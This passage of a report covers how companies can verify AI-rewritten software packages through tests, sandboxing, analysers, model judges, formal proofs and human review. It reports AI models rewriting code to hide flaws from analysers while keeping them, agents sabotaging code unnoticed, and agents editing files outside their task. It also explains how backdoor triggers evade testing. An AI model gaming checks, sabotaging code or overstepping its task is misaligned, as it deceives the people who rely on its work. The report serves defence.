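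A company that rewrites a package with known flaws can check its version by running the tests that the maintainers added with each official fix. No such tests exist for flaws that the rewrite itself introduces.

A more demanding approach is to have a second AI agent attack the rewritten code. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a trial with 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent got past patches that had already passed validation. Giving each successful attack to the repair agent raised the final patches' scores on withheld security tests from 78% to 85% on one measure and from 42% to 63% on another. The paper calls this bounded testing, not proof, since an agent that finds no attack may have looked in the wrong place.

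### Differential testing

Differential testing uses the original program's behaviour as the expected results, so the tester doesn't have to write them. The tester runs the original on a set of inputs, records what it does, then runs the rewrite on the same inputs under the same conditions and compares the two. If the program uses the clock or random numbers, both versions have to receive the same values. Someone then has to decide whether each difference is a mistake.

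IDEAS, Intel's tool for translating C to Rust, compares the old and new code one piece at a time. Arvinte and Cornelius describe the process:

1. The tool picks a C function or data structure, usually after translating everything it depends on, and a model translates it into Rust.
2. The model also writes a wrapper, which lets the remaining C code call the new Rust function as if it were the old one. The tool fixes the wrapper's name and inputs in advance and rejects any answer that changes them.
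3. The tool replaces the old function with the wrapper. The program is now a mixture of C and Rust, but it still runs as a whole.
4. The tool runs the available tests on this mixture. If one fails, the model translates the function again from scratch. Otherwise, the tool moves on to the next piece.
5. Once everything is in Rust, the tool removes the wrappers.

This way, when a test fails, the cause is probably the piece that the tool has just replaced. Intel deliberately skipped step 4 when it translated the much larger libgit2 program, and the result compiled but contained unfinished functions.

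Many C libraries have too few tests for this method, so Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write some for 68 small libraries. The agent worked from the C code alone, in an isolated environment without administrator rights, and could see only one library at a time. Its tests cost about $13 per library and covered, on average, 88% of the branches (the alternative paths a program can take at each decision). When IDEAS used these tests during translation, the results were as good as with expert-written tests. The libraries had at most 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius expect that much larger codebases will need a more careful design.

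The branches that no test covered matter more when the code is untrusted, because hidden code would tend to be in them. Some of these branches handle rare but legitimate cases, and two of the 68 libraries contained code that no public function could reach. A list of uncovered branches is still a good place for a human reviewer to start.

Testers also have to choose what to compare. Meta's AutoPatchBench compares the internal states of functions, but Shen and colleagues object that this can reject good patches, because two programs can behave identically while working differently inside. Lexo compares only the returned results, so it can accept bad rewrites whose side effects differ from the original's. It is safer to compare everything that leaves the program, including error messages, changed files and network traffic.

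Differences in behaviour are often hard to interpret. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real Python repair tasks. Running all of the projects' available tests exposed 68 wrong patches. Differential tests against the developers' own fixes flagged 260, including 215 that the projects' tests had missed. But when people examined 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Often it was unclear what the program should have done with the input, or the developers' fix had changed something by accident.

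If a test comparing the rewrite with the original happens to activate a backdoor, a sanitized rewrite fails and a faithful copy passes. An automatic system that keeps correcting the rewrite until it matches could therefore restore the backdoor. Someone should find out why the original behaved as it did before changing the rewrite to match.

### How much random tests miss

A simple calculation shows how easily random tests miss rare behaviour. Suppose that one input in a million activates something hidden. The chance that 100,000 random tests all miss it is

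$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

| Number of random tests | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million trigger | Chance of missing a one-in-a-billion trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 3 million | 5% | 99.7% |
| 10 million | Under 0.01% | 99% |

Running three million tests is practical if the function is fast, but the backdoor's author decides how rare the trigger is. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a computer running a million tests per second would need about 585,000 years to try every possibility. Fuzzers and models that examine the code can do much better than random guessing because they look for inputs that reach new branches.

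The calculation also assumes that the right input is enough to trigger the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on something in the environment that the tests never set, no number of tests will trigger it. The event-stream backdoor needed a Copay release build, so ordinary tests of the package would always have missed it. Testers can vary the date, the country settings or the name of the surrounding program, but only if they think to do so.

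### Isolation and monitoring

To detect side effects, a tester has to observe the program from outside, usually by running it in an isolated environment and recording every file it opens, every other program it starts and every network address it contacts. The tester can do this for both the original and the rewrite, and reject the rewrite if it needs any access the original did not. A pass shows that the rewrite did nothing unexpected during those runs, but hidden code that stayed inactive would not appear in the record.

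Blocking access gives stronger protection than recording it. If a company blocks a package's network access in everyday use, the block still works when a trigger appears, even if nobody has found the trigger beforehand. It also matters less whether the rewriting model is trustworthy, because the block applies to whatever code the model wrote.

Ordinary isolation tools confine a whole program, not the separate packages inside it, so a text-formatting package in a web server normally shares the server's access to the network and to customers' files. Confining each package separately takes a specialised system such as NodeShield, and somebody has to decide what each package may do. Even then, a package that legitimately contacts a server can send it the wrong data, and a backdoor that acts through a function's result needs no special access. Isolation can also fail. Containers, the most common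 kind, share the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape.

### Static analysers

A static analyser can examine code that the tests never run. For most analysers, though, a clean report means only that the tool found none of the problems it checks for. In the experiment with misleading bug reports, even the better of two analysers missed most of the insecure patches.

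A clean report on rewritten code may mean only that the tool no longer detects a flaw that is still there. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) had a model attempt ordinary-looking rewrites that kept a flaw but no longer triggered its alert, and it succeeded for 26.2% of 172 flaws. A company should therefore keep the list of warnings about the original code and check what in the new version removed each problem. It should also avoid telling the model to keep rewriting until the warnings disappear, since the model can meet that goal without making the code safe.

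Some static checks give a guarantee because they reject any code they cannot prove safe. For example, according to Arvinte and Cornelius, a Rust program is free of memory errors if it compiles and neither it nor any of its dependencies contains code marked "unsafe". A gate can similarly reject every rewrite that imports a networking library, as long as the package doesn't need one and cannot get network access another way. These checks are narrow, so the Rust compiler accepted Intel's unfinished functions.

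### A second model as judge

Logic bugs violate the unstated rules for how software should work, but they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website that applies the same discount twice does not crash or misuse memory. In *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A model judge may therefore detect problems in a rewrite that tests and analysers would miss.

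A model's review of a rewrite is more useful when it reports a flaw than when it reports none, because a person or a test can often confirm the flaw. A review that reports no flaws shows only that this model didn't detect any.

A second judge helps less than one might expect, because models tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that each of two judges misses 30% of flaws. If their errors were independent, both would miss 9%. With the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured between AI judges, the share that both miss is

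$$0.3^2 + 0.21 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \approx 0.134$$

About 13% of flaws would then get past both judges, 50% more than if the judges missed flaws independently. The real figure for security flaws could be higher or lower, since the experiment did not measure it.

Errors that the judge shares with the rewriting model are probably a bigger problem. Any accidental flaws left in a finished rewrite are ones the rewriting model missed, and a similar model is likely to miss them too. A judge that finds 70% of flaws in a general benchmark may therefore find a smaller share in these rewrites. Using a judge from a different developer should help, but not if both models rely on the same wrong description of what the package does. It makes sense to let a judge block a rewrite, but not to let it excuse a failed test.

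### Formal verification and the 123-library project

Formal verification can cover every input, including those nobody would think to test. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers it well suited to language models because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof they write.

The obstacle to formal verification used to be the work of writing the proofs. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

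In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a project with the company Theorem that proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. All of them were already part of Google's OSS-Fuzz service. A fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes any given data to part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about all inputs up to a size limit. For a compiled program $B$ and an input $x$, the statement is roughly

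$$\text{for every } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, } B \text{ exits normally when run on } x$$

Exiting normally means that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that stops the program if something has gone wrong. No fuzzer could establish that the program exits normally on every input below 64 MB by trying them one at a time, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

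Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a system for computer-checked mathematics, and Rocq's core program, its kernel, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor instruction set, and assume that each program runs as a single thread.

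The proofs are too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, and about 180 million lines in total. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion. The difference hardly matters to a user, who has to trust the checker and understand the statement being proved but can ignore the proof.

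While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote patches for bugs it found, so in some cases the proof applies to a corrected version of the library and does not cover the uncorrected release.

This is close to what a rewriting gate would need, since a model changed the code and a separate program checked a proof about the result. But "never crashes" is a weak requirement by itself, because a program that ignores its input and exits immediately meets it. A model that has to deliver such a proof with its rewrite could drop a feature that is hard to verify, so the gate would still have to test that the package does its job.

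The comparison with seL4 somewhat exaggerates the progress for the same reason. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires, which is much more than showing that it never crashes. The newer projects do include some proofs of this stronger kind. OpenNET reports that Claude was also used to prove that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows the published standard.

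*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified machine code of libsignal, the library behind the encrypted messaging system Signal. The agents proved several properties, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read older messages. Properties like this are much closer to what users care about than the absence of crashes.

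### What lies outside a proof

A proof covers only the stated properties. A login library that accepts an attacker's extra password can still be proved never to crash. Likewise, a proof of memory safety doesn't show where a program sends its data.

The specification can also be wrong, or describe something other than the real program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a formal description of an existing software kit, which led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not evidence that the remaining code is correct. A proof about such a description applies to the real program only as far as the description matches it. In a rewriting gate, a model that misunderstands a package could put the same mistake into both the new code and the specification,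 and the proof would then succeed despite the mistake.

Specifications for real software are also long. The libsignal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and a formal description of how the processor works. That is less than half a percent of the length of the proofs, but three times as long as seL4's C code. Chaudhuri and colleagues had people guide the agent that wrote the specifications, and the proofs had to match the approved specifications.

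Announcements often leave out these limits. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint project to formally verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces mathematical evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs provided strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, similarly warns that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified". A company should therefore record exactly what was proved about a package and under what assumptions.

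The proofs in the 123-library project rest on restrictive assumptions. They do not cover two threads using a library at once, or a program calling it in ways that the entry points do not. A single-threaded proof would be of little use against mistakes like vinext's mix-ups between overlapping requests.

Compilers can also introduce mistakes, or a deliberate backdoor like Thompson's, that a proof about source code would not catch. Proving properties of the compiled program avoids this problem, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason for working with machine code. But the proof then applies only to that compiled program. Most servers use x86 or Arm processors, and if a company compiles one of the 123 libraries for them, the machine code will differ from the RISC-V version. The company still gets the bug fixes, but the proof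 does not cover its compiled code.

Proofs about code for the more common processors are now appearing. The libsignal proofs are about Arm code. Leip's team published what it believes is the first computer-checked proof to cover the whole run of an x86 Linux program that includes the standard C library.

### Reproducible builds

A check is useful only if the company ships the version it checked. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets a program that is identical bit for bit. Many builds are not reproducible because the tools insert the current time or a folder name, or process files in a different order each time. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove these variations and publish the exact versions of the tools they used. Several people can then build the program on separate computers and compare the hashes of the results.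 If an attacker has tampered with one of the computers, its result will differ from the others.

Like Wheeler's compiler check, a match doesn't show that the source code is harmless. It also can't reveal a tampered compiler that everyone used, which Wheeler's check can.

In the event-stream attack, the malicious version of flatmap-stream existed only on the npm registry, so anyone who had rebuilt the package from its public source and compared the two would have seen a difference. Comparing builds of Copay, however, would probably have revealed nothing, because everyone who built that release would have got the same altered program.

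Running the model is the step of an AI rewrite that is hard to reproduce. The practical solution is to run it once, save its output and treat the saved text as the source code from then on. Every test, analyser and reviewer then examines the same version, and the reproducible build starts from it. If the model later makes even a small correction, the code's fingerprint changes and the checks have to run again. For a proof about a compiled program, the company can compare fingerprints directly to make sure it ships the file the proof covers.

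## How well people catch flaws when they review code

Software checks leave some decisions to people, such as whether a package should be able to contact a particular server. But in experiments, people reviewing code often miss flaws, including well-known ones in short programs.

### Experiments with human-written code

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a thorough reviewer creates extra work for whoever checks the reports.

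In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people, most of them software professionals, review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Each person's code contained one of two vulnerabilities. The first was SQL injection, a textbook mistake in which a program puts a user's text directly into a database command. In the second, the program accepted a negative number of holiday days, so an employee who "bought" them would receive money.

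Of the 80 people who reviewed code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type. After this warning, 13 more people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the negative-number flaw, but 60 of the 146 never found the flaw in their code. A backdoor's author has no reason to imitate a textbook mistake, so the result for the negative-number flaw is probably the better guide to how often reviewers catch hidden malicious code. Even that rate may be too high, because nobody had tried to disguise the flaw.

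The same group then tested whether instructions help. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed 160 lines of Java that handled website registration. The code could write users' login details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method experts have long considered unsafe.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leaked details | Found the unsafe method |
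|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security flaws, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security flaws, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own count is 28 of 41, or 68%. It also says instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this compares odds, not detection rates. The effect is large either way, and telling reviewers to look for security flaws takes almost no effort. The checklists made no significant difference, even though both contained items that pointed to the two flaws.

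Of the instructed reviewers, 54% still missed the leaked login details. If two reviewers erred independently, both would miss that flaw 29% of the time ($0.54^2$). The real figure is probably higher, because many participants who missed a flaw gave the same reasons, such as not knowing enough about security. *SeRe* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,126 open-source projects in which more thorough reviews were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference.

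These experiments measured a human limitation that AI has not removed, so their main result should still hold for someone who reads a rewritten package unaided. The exact rates are less useful, because the participants in the two Java experiments were volunteers who reviewed unfamiliar code online, and people may take more care when their own product is at risk. But every participant was given code that contained a flaw, whereas someone who screens packages before use would see many sound ones in a row and might become less attentive.

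### Experiments with AI-written code

People seem to spend longer on code when they think a model wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same.

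The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. An earlier eye-tracking study, which Khojah and colleagues cite, found that people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs.

In less controlled settings, many people barely check for security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One immediately saw that the AI's code let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further concerns, and it listed some. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. With so few sessions, the true share of developers who catch such problems could be between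 2% and 43%.

Deliberate sabotage may be even harder to notice. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers worked with AI agents on a long programming task, and 94% failed to detect the sabotage.

An AI assistant might also help people repair flaws, but there is little evidence yet. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan a trial in which 60 freelance developers will fix vulnerabilities with and without AI. Hidden security tests will check whether each fix also stops attacks other than the one participants can test against. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, 8 of the 16 AI-assisted submissions passed all the security tests, compared with 7 of the 16 others.

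### Why a full rewrite is harder to review

Reviewers usually read a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. If a patch changes ten lines of a 1,000-line package, the reviewer can focus on those lines and the code that depends on them. After a full rewrite, the diff marks almost every old line as removed and every new line as added. The reviewer then has to understand the whole new program, and usually the old one too.

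Missing code is especially hard to notice. A deleted security check stands out in the diff of a patch, but in a rewrite it is one of hundreds of deleted lines, and the new version may perform the check somewhere else or not at all. Vinext's missing rule about private responses was one such omission. Translating one function at a time, as Intel's tool does, makes omissions easier to find because the reviewer can compare each old function with its replacement.

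The volume of code is also a problem. Khojah and colleagues gave participants up to ten minutes for files that averaged 77 lines. At that pace, the 1,400-line converter that Claude wrote for Singla and Davis would take three hours to read, and the 116,000 lines of Intel's libgit2 translation would take about 250 hours. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an older industry report, found that reviewers detected far fewer defects per line once a review covered more than 200 lines, and it recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once. This was not a controlled experiment, so large changes may simply have contained more routine code with fewer defects to find.

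A rewrite can be easier to review than the original if it is much smaller. A company that uses one function from a large package may need to read only 50 new lines, though it would still have to find out what the old function did in unusual cases.

### Whether judging a patch is as hard as writing one

FLAWED, the study in which only 26% of AI patches were clean fixes, questions whether reviewing such patches is worth the effort. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, it argues that to judge a complex patch with confidence, a reviewer often needs at least as much understanding as a programmer would need to write a correct one. Reviewers would also spend most of their time on patches they end up rejecting.

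The argument is convincing for the kind of flaw they chose, where the official fix changed several files, functions or paths through the program. A reviewer has to know every route to the dangerous component to judge whether a patch for Spring AI blocks them all, and someone who knows the routes could probably write the fix.

Simple patches are often quick to review. If a program reads one item past the end of a list, a reviewer can often confirm a one-line correction in minutes, while finding the cause may have taken hours. Wheeler also notes that AI does better on flaws with such local fixes. But some short patches are harder to review. The AI patch that broke PHP's range function only added a check, but to see the mistake, a reviewer had to know that the function should accept numbers written as text.

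Machine checks, such as those done by the Rust compiler or a proof checker, can also let reviewers judge code without following every line. But reading the roughly 26,000 lines that people have to trust in the libsignal proofs would still take 56 hours at the pace of the eye-tracking experiment. The argument in FLAWED also still applies to any behaviour that these checks don't cover.

Mierczuk and colleagues recommend oversight by skilled engineers who know the codebase. A company that rewrites someone else's package usually lacks that knowledge, though the package's maintainers may have it.

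### The growing amount of code to review

AI has increased the amount of code that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that developers at one company submitted about 36% more changes per month after they adopted AI, or about 15% more after adjusting for trends that affected all developers at the same time. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These figures don't measure whether the reviews became worse.

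Each change may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of discussion. In a survey for *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), participants most often said that AI had written 31% to 60% of the code they reviewed. The researchers sought people with experience of AI-written changes, so the share is probably lower among developers in general.

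Many AI-written changes seem to get little human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that most AI-written changes in a large collection from GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. The researchers counted a change as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, so they may have missed cases where someone read the code carefully and approved it without commenting.

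Open-source maintainers have few resources for reviewing AI contributions. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, describes a paper by six experts who accept that these contributions may improve but point out that a person still has to assess them. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used projects, took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income. Zorz adds that figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect.

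### Current guidance and the evidence for it

Three organisations have published advice that applies to AI rewrites. Wheeler's guide is from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Czarniak's is from Google's Mandiant, and the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* is from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance.

| Advice | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Do not assume that AI can fix every vulnerability | Wheeler | Repair experiments |
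| Treat text in the code and its bug reports as untrusted | OWASP, Czarniak | Experiments, especially with models that change code |
| Limit what the model can reach | OWASP, Czarniak | Cases of agents breaking rules; the choice of controls is mostly judgement |
| Keep each change within its task | OWASP | Mostly judgement, with some observational evidence on the size of changes |
| Use checks that do not depend on the model | OWASP | Experiments on shared errors |
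| Make a named person responsible | OWASP, Czarniak | Judgement |

Czarniak recommends limiting a model's reach by running it in an isolated container without special privileges. Its credentials should expire quickly and work only for the code under review. A model can't leak a password it has no access to, though no experiment discussed here measured how much harm these precautions prevent.

OWASP warns that agents often change files unrelated to their task, such as build settings, and that reviewers miss these edits because they focus on the change they asked for. It calls this the most common review failure when agents write code, but gives no figures. Its advice concerns the scope of a change, and the 200-line limit comes only from the older industry report.

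Models can miss vulnerabilities in their own code, which is a reason to use independent checks as well. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of code they had written, each with a vulnerability that an automatic solver had proved. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed the other 19 (21%). But independent checks can also fail. The static analyser CodeQL detected none of the proven vulnerabilities, so a company should test whether a tool can find the kind of flaw the company is worried about.

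*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) could not test whether AI reviewers miss the same flaws as AI authors, because its data did not show which models had written the code or which flaws were real. The experiments on correlated errors are better evidence, though most did not involve security reviews.

The advice to name a responsible person rests on judgement, but it matches what reviewers want. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that reviewers of AI-written changes wanted credible evidence of testing and a clear human owner. The survey does not show whether having an owner makes the code safer.

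### A worked review of one rewritten package

Suppose a company wants to use a 400-line JavaScript package that turns dates into text and needs no access to files or the network. A model has read the package and written a 180-line replacement. The procedure below combines the guidance with the experimental results, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The reviewer should receive:

- the original as published on the npm registry, because the development copy may differ
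- a short description of what the package should do and what it may access, which a person wrote before the rewrite
- the saved text of the rewrite, its fingerprint, the model's version and the prompt, which 14 of the 32 participants in the eye-tracking experiment used in their reviews
- a list that matches each function and check in the original to its replacement, with unmatched ones at the top
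- results from tests that the rewriting model neither wrote nor edited, and a list of the branches that no test reached
- every difference in behaviour between the two versions on the same inputs, including any files, programs or network addresses they used
- the static analyser's warnings about the original, with the change that removed each one
- an explicit instruction to look for security flaws.

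Software can reject some rewrites before anyone reads them. It should do so if:

- the new version tries to use files, the network or other programs
- it adds a dependency, or changes installation scripts, build settings or the instruction files that AI agents read
- the model has deleted a test or made one less strict
- the code contains invisible characters or ones that change the direction of the text, since these can mislead a reader
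- any required check fails, runs out of time or gives no verdict
- the fingerprint of the code differs from that of the version the tests covered.

The reviewer should reject the rewrite if it drops an old check without a good reason, behaves differently from the original in a way nobody can explain, or contains code whose purpose is still unclear.

In this example, the new version passes every automatic check. The list of unmatched code shows that the original rejected any date format longer than 1,000 characters. The replacement has no such limit, and no test checks for it. The project's history shows that a maintainer added the limit after someone froze a website with a very long format. The reviewer rejects the rewrite, asks for the limit to be restored and has a colleague write a test for it. All the checks then run again on the corrected version.

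The reviewer would have missed this flaw if the list of conditions had been incomplete, so the model that wrote the replacement should not be the only source of the list. A simple program can extract every condition from the original, and the reviewer can look up a few by hand. Rejecting the rewrite doesn't make the original safe, so until a rewrite passes, the company can do without the package or run the original with its access blocked.

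Reading both versions once, 580 lines in total, would take about 75 minutes at the pace of the eye-tracking experiment. Doing the same for the 1,581 packages behind the Kubernetes program that Cox examined would take nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person, not counting updates. A company with that many dependencies would have time to review only a few of them this way, such as packages that handle passwords or untrusted data.
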